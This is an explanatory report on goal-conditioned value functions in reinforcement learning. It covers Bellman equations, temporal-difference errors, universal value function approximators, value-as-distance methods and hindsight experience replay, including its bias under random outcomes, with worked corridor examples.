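# Goal-conditioned value in reinforcement learning: how the worth of an outcome depends on the goal being pursued

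## Rewards, values and three meanings of "goal"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numbers that score what happens to it. The agent may be a robot, a chess program or a mathematical model of a rat in a maze, and psychologists use the same equations to describe how people learn. In the usual textbook set-up, one fixed rule determines the scores. But people and many artificial agents pursue different goals at different times, and an outcome that counts as a success under one goal may be a failure, or irrelevant, under another. A goal-conditioned value function therefore takes two inputs, the agent's state and its current goal, and returns a number for how promising that state is given that goal.

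The mathematics of goal-conditioned value is mostly simple, but the words "goal" and "depends" are ambiguous. Researchers use "goal" for at least three different things, and the worth of an outcome can depend on a goal in several ways, one of which can hold when another doesn't.

### Five cells in a row

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, starts from the concepts of state, action, policy and reward. A state is, informally, whatever information the agent has about its situation at a given moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward is a single number the agent receives at each step, which defines which events are good or bad in the problem.

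An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The state is the agent's current cell. The agent can step left or right, but a step left in cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the agent in place. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches cell 5, where the episode (one complete run) ends. Every other reward is 0.

Rewards alone are a poor guide to action here. In cells 1, 2 and 3 either step brings a reward of 0, so an agent that looked only one reward ahead would have no reason to prefer right to left. It needs a forecast. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

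G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the cell the agent is in now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's contribution to the return by a tenth. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. If the policy is "always step right", the reward lies four steps away from cell 1, so the value of cell 1 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The top row of the table gives the values of the other cells.

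| Policy and reward | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always step right; 1 on arrival | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at every step; 1 on arrival | 0.247 | 0.302 | 0.425 | 0.641 | 1 |
| Always step right; −1 per step until arrival | −3.439 | −2.71 | −1.9 | −1 | 0 |

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses the convention of the top row, in which the best achievable value of a state is γ raised to the power of the number of steps to the goal. The value therefore depends only on the distance to the goal. *GTRL* (2026), a paper on algorithms for learning such values, mentions in passing that the same numbers can also be read as probabilities. If the episode has a 10% chance of ending early at every step, then 0.656 is the probability that an agent starting from cell 1 reaches cell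 5 before that happens.

The table includes the coin-tossing row because people tend to forget that a state's value always depends on the policy the agent follows. The corridor and its rewards are the same as in the row above, but cell 1 is worth well under half as much because the agent wanders back and forth. When people speak of "the" value of a state, they usually mean its value under the best available policy.

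The bottom row changes the reward instead. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both schemes, a reward of 1 at the goal or −1 for every step before it, and gives a formula for recovering the distance from either. Each value in the bottom row is the corresponding value in the top row minus 1, then multiplied by 10. The order of the cells and the best policy stay the same, although no cell now has a positive value.

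(A warning for anyone who checks these figures against the textbook. Sutton and Barto count the reward that follows the next action at full weight and give the end state a value of 0, so that their version of the top row would run 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0. The difference is one of bookkeeping.)

Look along the top row again and each value is 0.9 times its neighbour to the right. That is a small instance of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

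V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over whatever the policy and the environment might do. For cell 3 under "always step right" this gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the coin-tosser the average runs over both neighbours.

An agent that doesn't know the values can learn them by nudging its estimates until the two sides of the equation agree. The gap it finds on a given step is the reward prediction error:

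δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Engineers call δ the temporal-difference error. Neuroscientists use "reward prediction error" a little more broadly, but Sutton and Barto note that they generally mean this. Suppose the agent correctly values cell 5 at 1, guesses 0 for all the others, always steps right, and corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first run, nothing changes until the step from cell 4 to cell 5, where δ is 0.9 and the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.45. On the second run, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 produces an error of 0.405, even though no reward arrives there. Further runs extend the estimates back towards cell 1. Once the estimates are right, the errors vanish, and δ is 0 even when the agent collects its reward. If the agent then steps back from cell 3 to cell 2, δ is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154, although the corridor contains no negative reward.

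The same quantity, or something close to it, appears in the brain. Sutton and Barto review experiments in which dopamine-producing neurons fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, respond much less to a fully predicted one, and drop below their background rate when a predicted reward is omitted. The match is imperfect, though. When a reward comes early, the simplest version of the theory predicts a dip in activity at the time the reward was originally due, but no dip occurs.

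### What people mean by "goal"

In the corridor, the goal can mean reaching cell 5 or getting as large a return as possible. Both uses are standard, and *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) says the word "lives a conflicted life" in this field. Sutton and Barto's book uses both. Its formal chapter identifies an agent's goal with maximizing reward, a position known as the reward hypothesis, while its opening examples include a man making breakfast, with goals such as grasping a spoon and getting to the refrigerator.

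The spoon and the refrigerator are goals in the sense of a *state to reach*. The phrase "goal-conditioned" uses this sense, and Jeon and Lee stipulate that any state can be a goal. In practice the target is often a set of states. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) stresses that a goal leaves some variables open because they don't matter. For example, a person who wants to be in the kitchen usually doesn't care which foot is forward on arrival. The same paper rules out "increasing reward" as a goal in the narrow sense, because there is no particular value at which general improvement is complete.

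Elsewhere the goal is a *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as the usual view in reinforcement learning. They argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, that is, from which ways of acting earn more total reward than others. For example, the top and bottom rows of the corridor table differ in the size and sign of their numbers but put the cells in the same order. On this view a goal needn't have an end point. A robot that earns a point for every empty can it collects has a goal in this sense, but no state in which it is finished.

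A goal state can easily be turned into a reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two ways: give a reward of 1 if the current state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise, or give a reward equal to minus the remaining distance, which lets the agent learn before it reaches the goal. Some researchers therefore include both the state and the reward function in the definition of a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) adds a third component that governs the time scale for achieving the goal. These definitions are tidy and probably the right ones for building systems,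 but they can hide that a single description is compatible with many reward functions, as when "Be in cell 5" fits both the top row and the bottom row.

The remaining sense comes more from psychology and economics than from engineering. Here a goal is a *level that divides success from failure*, such as a sales quota, a pass mark or a target weight. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), a review of how goals shape learning in people and animals, defines goals as representations of future states that an agent is motivated to realize. This is the first sense with the agent's motivation added. The review later describes goals as reference points that determine which outcomes count as gains and which as losses, which concerns how an agent judges an outcome rather than which state it tries to reach.

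### The runner's three goals

A marathon runner can have all three kinds of goal at once. She wants to cross the finish line, which is a state. She prefers a faster time, which could be written as a reward of −1 for every minute on the course. She has also told her friends that she will finish in under four hours, which is a level.

The three senses of "goal" group finishing times of 3:58, 4:02 and 4:30 differently. All three runs reach the same state, since she crosses the line in each. The reward function gives −238, −242 and −270, so the two fastest runs are nearly equal and the slowest is far behind. Judged by her level, 3:58 is a success and the other two are failures. The level can also change while the state and reward function stay the same. A training partner might also want to finish and care about every minute, but hope for 4:30. If both finish in 4:02, they reach the same state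 with the same reward, but only she falls short of her level.

Real runners do seem to treat such levels as special. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a study of more than nine million marathon finishing times, found that the times bunch at round numbers such as four hours, partly because runners adjust their effort near the end. The summary of the working-paper version adds that explicit rewards cannot explain the bunching. This suggests that the level has an effect that external rewards do not, which is a reason to keep the senses of "goal" apart. A reward function could still describe these runners if it included a private bonus for breaking four hours, which would make the level part of the reward. But a designer who looked only at prizes and qualifying times would leave that bonus out.

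Migó and Treadway (2026), in *What's the Goal?*, a paper on depression and anxiety, report that "goal" has no consensus definition and list several in current use, including a desired state, a reward function and a set of task rules. They also explain why this matters for interpreting experiments. In a learning experiment, one participant may be trying to win as much as possible while another is mainly trying to avoid mistakes. Their choices may differ because they learn differently or because they want different things, and an analysis that assumes everyone has the same goal can't distinguish between these explanations.

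### What exactly depends on the goal?

The claim that an outcome's worth depends on the goal can mean three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

It can mean that *the reward depends on the goal*. The agent in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 5 if that is its goal, but nothing if it is trying to get to cell 1. This seems to be the normal case for people and animals. Molinaro and Collins give the example of a juicy burger, which may not appeal to someone who has just eaten a large meal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) goes further, claiming that living agents typically have no true reward function apart from their current goals.

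It can mean that *the value depends on the goal*. This usually follows from the previous claim, since values are forecasts of rewards, but a cell's value can depend on the goal even when the reward for standing in it does not. Standing in cell 4 earns a reward of 0 whether the agent is heading for cell 5 or cell 1, but the cell's value is 0.9 in the first case and 0.729 in the second. The value can change with the goal even when the rule for giving rewards stays the same. Suppose an outsider pays 1 for reaching cell 5, whatever the agent's goal. Counted in those payments, cell 3 is worth 0.81 to an agent heading for cell 5 and nothing to an agent that walks to cell 1 and stays there, because the two agents behave differently.

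Or it can mean that *the goal sets the zero between gain and loss*. The corridor task doesn't require this. Whichever cell is the goal, a reward of 1 on arrival produces no losses and a reward of −1 per step produces only losses, yet the agent walks the same way under both. For the runner, the zero is four hours, so 3:58 is a two-minute gain and 4:02 is a two-minute loss. Subtracting her time from four hours doesn't by itself change the ranking of her finishing times. It starts to matter if gains and losses are treated differently, as in prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains.

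This zero is also easy to confuse with the zero of the prediction error. Suppose the runner aims for four hours but expects 4:10 after a winter of poor training. If she finishes in 4:05, she is five minutes slower than her goal but five minutes faster than she expected.

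## Goal-conditioned value functions

So far, the corridor has had one goal, cell 5. Suppose the agent must sometimes reach cell 1 instead. A designer could give it two separate value functions and switch between them. A single goal-conditioned value function can replace both by taking the goal as an input, but to define it precisely, the reward and the policy must also depend on the goal.

The reward becomes r(s, a, g), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s when its goal is g. It includes the action because some rewards are reduced by the fuel or effort an action uses, though in the corridor only the cell matters. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s while pursuing g. The value V(s, g) is the return the agent can expect from s if it follows the policy for g and collects the rewards for g. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action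 a leads from s to s′ does not depend on g. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) use this to distinguish a goal from a task, since a new goal changes only the rewards, while a new task may change how the world responds to actions.

The Bellman equation keeps its old form, with the same g on both sides:

V(s, g) = Σₐ π(a | s, g) · [ r(s, a, g) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, g) ]

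The sums are the average written as E in the earlier version. For each goal this is an ordinary Bellman equation, and an agent can learn the values as usual, by computing a prediction error with the goal held fixed. The values below are for an agent that always walks straight to its goal in the corridor.

| Goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Prediction error for a step from cell 3 to cell 4 |
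|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.154 |

Cell 3 is halfway between the two goals and has a value of 0.81 under either. If the agent steps right into cell 4, the immediate reward is 0 under both goals, but the errors differ. Under goal 5 the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, because the value of cell 3 already accounts for this progress. Under goal 1 it is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154.

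The estimate of 0.81 for cell 3 under goal 1 was correct for an agent that walks left. This agent stepped right, so lowering the estimate by 0.154 would be a mistake. Many algorithms therefore learn an action value, Q(s, a, g), which is the return expected from taking action a in state s and then following the policy for goal g. Under goal 1, stepping left from cell 3 has an action value of 0.81 and stepping right has an action value of 0.656. The difference of 0.154 is how much one step in the wrong direction reduces the expected return.

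### When does a goal end?

The original corridor stopped the episode at cell 5, but the agent may now have to walk from cell 5 to cell 1, so the stopping rule must also depend on the goal. In their fuller definition, Schaul and colleagues give each goal its own reward function and its own discount, which can vary from state to state and equals 0 where the goal counts as finished. In this report's notation, a continuation function γ(s, g) replaces the constant γ in the Bellman equation. It is 0 in the goal cell (cell 5 for goal 5, cell 1 for goal 1) and 0.9 everywhere else.

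The continuation function also helps define the goal. If the reward for being in cell 5 is still 1, but γ(s, g) is 0.9 there too and the agent can stay in cell 5 by walking into the end wall, the goal changes from reaching cell 5 to staying in it. Cell 5 is now worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and cell 1 is worth 6.56. The agent still walks the corridor the same way, but on a slippery hill the new goal might change its behavior, because the fastest route to the top may carry it over the other side, and to stay at the top it must arrive slowly.

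### From distance tables to universal value functions

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning. A companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, spells out the quantity it learns. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. It is 0 if s is already the goal, and otherwise

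DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · minₐ′ DG(s′, a′, g)

Kaelbling's algorithm uses no reward function, only a named goal and a count of steps. In the corridor, DG for stepping right from cell 3 is 2 under goal 5 and 4 under goal 1. The algorithm's motivating case was a delivery robot given one destination after another. Because a single observed step can update the table for every goal, it learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed.

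The drawback was the size of the table, which needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. The corridor needs 50 entries, but a 100-by-100 grid with four moves needs 400 million. Kaelbling reduced the table's size by scattering landmarks over the space. The agent stores detailed distances only within its own region and to neighbouring landmarks, and heads for the next landmark on the way to its goal. This version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at the start, but its final routes were slightly worse.

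Kaelbling's goals were all states to reach as soon as possible. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) dropped that restriction. Its general value function takes four functions as inputs: a policy, a reward, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward on stopping. All four can differ from those of the agent's main problem. In a game with a final reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, using a reward of 1 per move and nothing at the end makes the value a forecast of how many moves remain. The stopping rule can also take effect without interrupting anything in the world. A runner's race ends at the finish line, but a value function can instead end when the runner gets home for dinner, which may be what the runner's spouse cares about.

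Horde was a large collection of small learners, called demons, each estimating one such function. They all learned in parallel from whatever the robot was doing. Because a robot can follow only one policy at a time, this required off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from the actions of another. Some demons predicted what would happen under a fixed policy, while others learned how to achieve a goal. Sutton and colleagues showed that both kinds of learning worked in real time on a mobile robot with sensors for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields.

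But a separate learner for every goal can't use the fact that nearby goals have similar values. A learner for one spot on the floor learns nothing about a spot ten centimetres away. Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate learners with one function approximator, such as a neural network, that receives the state and the goal together. They called it a universal value function approximator because it returns a value for any goal in the chosen set, including goals absent from its training.

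One of their training methods starts from a table with a row for every observed state and a column for every observed goal. A standard factorization compresses the table into a short list of numbers for each state and each goal. Multiplying a state's list by a goal's list entry by entry and summing the products gives approximately the value in the table. Two networks then learn to produce these lists from the raw descriptions of states and goals. In a small grid world, this method was about ten times faster than training a network on the values directly.

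When the training goals were a random half of the positions in a grid world, the network gave useful values for the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in only three of them. The network extrapolated only weakly to goals in the fourth room, where the resulting policy scored about 24% on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, a network trained on 29 pellets produced plausible values for five others. Learning directly from the network's own estimates, without separate demons to supply the targets, was prone to instability.

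### Values as distances

For goals that are states to reach, the value has a particularly simple form. Let T be the number of steps until the agent first arrives at g. It receives a single reward of 1, delayed by T steps, so that

V(s, g) = E[γᵀ]

If the agent never arrives, T is infinite and the contribution is 0. Researchers call this the hitting-time form. In a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result in the same state, the smallest possible T is the length d(s, g) of the shortest route. The best achievable value is therefore γ^(d(s, g)), as in the corridor.

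When the number of steps to the goal is random, value depends on more than the average number of steps. The coin-tossing agent from the earlier table takes 20 steps on average to get from cell 1 to cell 5. If value depended only on that average, cell 1 would be worth 0.9²⁰, or 0.122. Its actual value is 0.247, because quick runs raise the average of γᵀ more than slow runs lower it.

This can change which route is best. Suppose one route always takes 5 steps, and another takes either 1 step or 11, with equal probability. The first route is better by Kaelbling's step count, since the second takes 6 steps on average. But the discounted values are 0.590 for the first route and 0.607 for the second, so an agent that maximizes V(s, g) takes the second. Discounting creates this preference for risk, even though nobody chose it explicitly.

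Distances also obey the triangle inequality. A trip from s to g can't be longer than a trip from s to g by way of some third state w:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), and therefore V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

Here V is the best achievable value, and the sum becomes a product because distances are exponents. Going from cell 2 to cell 4 through cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same value as the direct route, because cell 3 lies on it. Going through cell 1 gives 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, values are negative distances and add instead of multiplying. *Mollified Value Learning* (Viswanath, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The distance need not be symmetric. With a one-way door, for example, getting from s to g can take far fewer steps than getting back.

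An ordinary Bellman update carries information back one step at a time, so a goal 1,024 steps away may need 1,024 rounds of updates. *Transitive RL* (2025) joins two known stretches into a longer one, which in the best case doubles the range each round and reaches the same goal in 10. But choosing the most promising waypoint favors waypoints whose values are overestimated. Jeon and Lee therefore split each recorded route at its midpoint instead of choosing a waypoint, and learn the short stretches before the long ones. They then use a separate update to look for shortcuts between routes. On five especially long tasks from a standard benchmark, their method averaged 64, compared with the previous best of 55.

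These methods are safest in deterministic environments. The inequality for values still holds when outcomes are random, because an agent can always head for w and switch to g on arrival, but the product may fall well short of the true value for every waypoint. For example, a step might land the agent in a left-hand or right-hand room with equal probability, each one step from the exit and with no passage between them. The exit is always two steps from the start, so the starting point is worth 0.81. However, the value of trying to reach the left-hand room is only 0.45, and the product through that room is 0.405. The right-hand room gives the same result. A method can also overestimate values if it treats every recorded step as repeatable, because it will mistake a lucky outcome for a reliable shortcut. *GTRL* handles random outcomes by adding the ordinary one-step update, which averages over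 what actually happens next.

### Pursuing one goal, scored by another

V(s, g) uses g both to choose the policy and to choose the rewards. These goals can differ, as with the outsider who rewarded reaching cell 5 whatever the agent's goal. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the general case with separate goals for the policy and the rewards. The value can be above 0 even when the goals differ. An agent heading from cell 2 to cell 5 has a value of 0.81 if the reward is for reaching cell 4, because it passes through cell 4 on the way.

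Such mixed values are useful. Slides by Schaul and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether a robot will hit the wall if it aims for the nearest wall, and whether it will if it goes for the door. Mixed values also arise whenever one part of a system sets goals for another. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a manager sets sub-goals for sub-managers, and a sub-manager is rewarded for achieving its sub-goal even if this doesn't advance the manager's own goal. The same behaviour can then have a high value under the sub-manager's rewards and a low one under the manager's. It's safest to reserve V(s, g) for the case where the two goals match and to name both goals otherwise.

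Keeping the policy fixed while the scores vary has the mathematical advantage that value depends linearly on the rewards, as Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) explain in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*. If an agent can earn a reward in either of two places, its total value is the sum of the values for each place alone. In matrix form, this is V = MR, where R lists the rewards of all states and M records how much discounted time the policy will spend in each state.

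Matched values don't add up in this way. In cell 3, the values for goal 1 and goal 5 are both 0.81, so they sum to 1.62. But an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching each end needs two steps to reach the first and four more to reach the second, so its best return is 0.9² + 0.9⁶, or about 1.34. The sum of 1.62 is the combined return of two agents walking in opposite directions. A complete table of V(s, g) for single destinations therefore doesn't directly give the value of a goal that combines several of them.

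### Goals that are not states

Under this definition, the goal g can be anything that picks out a reward function and a continuation function, so it need not be a state. Blier and colleagues allow a goal to be a target value for some features of the state, such as the position of a robot's hand with the elbow left free. Klissarov and colleagues include numbers, vectors and programs among the labels that researchers use to select a behaviour. A program can serve as a goal if it takes a state and returns true or false. A sentence such as "tidy the table" can also serve as a goal, but only together with a way to decide which tables count as tidy. Two systems that receive the same sentence but use different tests for tidiness therefore have different goals.

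The triangle inequality is no longer guaranteed under this generalization, because it relied on w being a single place where one trip ends and the next begins. If w is "anywhere in the kitchen", the agent may arrive at the door farthest from where it needs to go next. The value of a trip from the middle of the kitchen then overstates the value of the trip from that door.

A goal encoding can also discard information the agent needs. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a number line, and the same example works in the corridor. Suppose the encoding keeps only the goal's distance from the agent. In the corridor, that distance determines the value exactly. But for an agent in cell 3, goals in cells 1 and 5 are both at distance 2, so the agent can't tell whether to go left or right.

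They found the same problem in a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. When given correct intermediate goals, policies that used a goal encoding learned from values succeeded much less often than policies whose encoding was trained along with the choice of actions. The learned values rose towards the goal along good routes, as they should, so poor value estimates did not explain the gap. An agent that uses a compressed version of g can therefore act badly even when V(s, g) is accurate.

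### Is the goal just part of the state?

One could argue that goal-conditioned value is nothing new, because the state and the goal can be combined into a larger state x = (s, g). The reward then depends on x, and actions change s but not g. The Bellman equation for V(s, g) becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for V(x), and a single fixed rule again determines all the rewards. The corridor with two goals becomes a problem with ten states, made up of two separate copies of the corridor.

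This is mathematically correct, and it is useful because results about ordinary value functions carry over at once. But value still depends on the goal. Standing in cell 5 is worth 1 in one copy and 0.656 in the other. The state description now includes the goal, and if we leave the goal out when describing outcomes, the same outcome can still have different values.

The larger state also hides structure that a learner could use. The two copies of the corridor have the same layout, so an agent that discovers in one copy that a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 has discovered it for the other. A learner that treats the ten states as unrelated has to find it out twice. And the triangle inequality multiplies V(s, w), a value from the copy where w is the goal, by V(w, g), a value from the copy where g is the goal. The Bellman equation for x never compares these numbers, because no action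 leads from one copy to another. (An agent that can change its own goal would connect the copies, which raises problems of its own.)

In continuous spaces, ignoring the structure can prevent learning. A robot arm that moves at random will never hit an exact target position. Blier and colleagues point out that a standard algorithm applied to the pair (s, g), with a reward only when the two are equal, therefore never receives a reward. One remedy is to reward any position within a small distance of the target. Blier and colleagues instead note that every step reaches some possible goal, so the problem has "rewards everywhere". They derive learning rules that exploit this and remain stable as the allowed distance from the target shrinks to zero.

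### Recovering the world from the values

If the values for many goals depend on the same transition probabilities, it should be possible to infer those probabilities from the values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this works.

An observer who knows the agent's action values and rewards, but not where its actions lead, may need more than one goal to work out where a step leads. If the goal is cell 3, the five cells are worth 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent in cell 1 values stepping right at 0.81. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9, the observer concludes that the step leads to a cell worth 0.9, which could be cell 2 or cell 4. If the goal is cell 5, the same step has a value of 0.656, so it must lead to a cell worth 0.729, and only cell 2 has that value.

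The observer would have succeeded with goal 5 alone, because no two cells have the same value under that goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite, deterministic worlds, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions are coincidences such as the ties under goal 3.

Random outcomes make the problem harder because the observer must recover several probabilities from averages. Suppose an action in cell 3 leads to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability. Under goal 5, the average value of the next cell is 0.8145. An action that moved the agent to cell 5 with probability 0.46 and to cell 1 otherwise would give the same average. Each additional goal gives another equation for the probabilities. In general, the proof requires at least as many goals as states, with rewards varied enough that no equation can be derived from the others. Fewer goals are enough if each action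 can lead to only a few states.

Evaluating more policies or discount factors can't replace evaluating more goals. The paper constructs worlds with as few as four states in which knowing the values of a single reward function under every policy and discount factor is not enough to determine the transitions.

In continuous spaces, the goals generally have to cover the space or at least a region of it, though a finite number is enough for some smooth reward functions in deterministic worlds. When a continuous world is random, the proofs apply only to agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal, which excludes most goal-conditioned agents.

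Letcher and colleagues extract the transitions in practice with a method they call P-learning. Q-learning adjusts values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for the world, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a model of the world until the equation balances. They tested it on a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions for its fingertip, far fewer than the theory requires.

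The arm's action values were quite inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was about 0.0001. This is possibly because training had made neighbouring values consistent with one another before it made them correct, and P-learning depends on that consistency. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal at reaching a distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles and a target speed of rotation, even though the original agent had never received a reward for speed.

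In a second experiment, a simulated car had to build up momentum to climb a hill. One agent trained on target positions and another on target velocities. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can learn similar models of the world. I am a little cautious about this interpretation because the two models also share most of their errors, some of which could come from the extraction method.

 

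The method requires an agent that learns action values and knowledge of the rewards it trained on, and the theory assumes that the agent can observe the full state. Letcher and colleagues have not yet tested it in very large environments. Within these limits, values for a single goal can combine information about the agent's goal with information about how its environment works, but an observer can separate the two using values for enough different goals.

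## One experience judged under many goals

An agent in the corridor starts in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal. It steps left twice, runs out of time and ends in cell 1. Every reward is 0, so an ordinary learner gets almost no information from the run about how to reach cell 5. But the same two steps are the shortest route to cell 1. If the agent changes the recorded goal to cell 1, the run counts as a success and the agent can learn from it.

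This replacement is called relabelling. It is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not where each action leads, so a step left from cell 2 leads to cell 1 whatever the agent was trying to do. Kaelbling's table could be updated for every goal after each step, but a robot's workspace contains infinitely many possible goals, so a learner there has to choose which ones to substitute.

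### Hindsight experience replay

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) chose goals that the agent had reached by accident.

1. *Store.* The agent saves each step in a memory, along with its goal and reward. Here it saves the steps from cell 3 to cell 2 and from cell 2 to cell 1, both with goal 5 and a reward of 0.
2. *Substitute the goal.* It saves a second copy of each step with a different goal. In the simplest version this is the state in which the episode ended, here cell 1.
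3. *Recompute the reward.* Under goal 1, arriving in cell 1 earns a reward of 1.
4. *Update.* The learner draws steps at random from the originals and the copies, and applies the usual Bellman update to each. If its estimates start at 0 and it corrects them by half the error, the value of stepping left from cell 2 under goal 1 rises to 0.45. Later draws carry part of this back to cell 3.

The learning algorithm must be off-policy, because an agent trying to reach cell 1 might have acted differently. The designer must also supply a reward rule that works for any goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions: each goal has a yes-or-no reward, and a known function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The second assumption is easy to meet when goals are positions and harder when they are sentences, since many sentences can correctly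 describe the same state of a table.

The benefit of relabelling comes from a neural network that generalizes between goals. Learning about cell 1 doesn't help a table-based agent reach cell 5. Andrychowicz and colleagues showed the benefit on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but with relabelling it solved the task for 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, nearly all of which it had never seen.

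Their main experiment used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to the target. A standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of the three tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding only, but with relabelling the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. (Picking up the box needed some help: half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper.)

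Substitute goals worked best when they were four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same episode, and only this choice nearly solved the sliding task. Goals drawn from anywhere in the training history worked worst. A reward based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling, although in theory it should help an agent that never succeeds. Some robot arms trained with this reward learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way lowered the reward.

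Andrychowicz and colleagues then moved the trained pick-up policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two trials out of five. The camera's estimates of the box's position were slightly off, and the policy had trained only on exact positions from the simulation. After they retrained it with about a centimetre of random error in the positions, the robot succeeded in all five trials.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models that carry out multi-step tasks. After a task, *RELACE* (2026) rewrites the model's context to include the final outcome, whether or not the task succeeded. It then estimates how much credit each of the model's recorded actions deserves by comparing how likely the action is with and without this information.

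### When luck looks like skill

Relabelling can go wrong when an action's outcome is partly random. Suppose an agent starts on the ground floor of a building, and the designer assigns it one of ten upper floors as its goal, each equally often. The agent has two actions. The stairs take eight steps and lead only to floor 10. The lift takes one step, stops at a random floor and breaks down. Either way, the agent stays on the floor it reaches.

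If the goal is floor 10, the stairs are better. They always work, so their value is 0.9⁸, or 0.430. The lift works one time in ten, so its value is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

Suppose the agent takes the lift 100 times, regardless of its goal, and saves each ride twice, once with the original goal and once with the floor it reached as the goal. About 10 rides had floor 10 as their original goal, and about one of these got there. About 10 of the 100 rides ended on floor 10, and each of these has a copy with floor 10 as the goal. The memory therefore holds about 20 records of lift rides with floor 10 as the goal, and about 11 of them are successes.

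| Action under goal "floor 10" | True success rate | True value | Success rate in memory | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 100% | 0.430 | 100% | 0.430 |
| Lift | 10% | 0.090 | 55% | 0.495 |

The agent learns to take the lift and misses floor 10 nine times out of ten. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because new rides add successes and failures to the memory in the same proportions. Storing four relabelled copies of each ride, one of the settings that worked best for the robot arm, would make the mistake worse by raising the apparent success rate to 82%.

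The Bellman equation averages over an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Relabelling sets the goal after the outcome is known, so it selects the attempts that happened to reach that goal. Attempts that ended elsewhere are mostly stored as successes for other goals.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove a general version of this. In any finite world with an added action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there, hindsight experience replay overestimates that action for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose this action every time. They compare the error to hindsight bias in people, who tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it.

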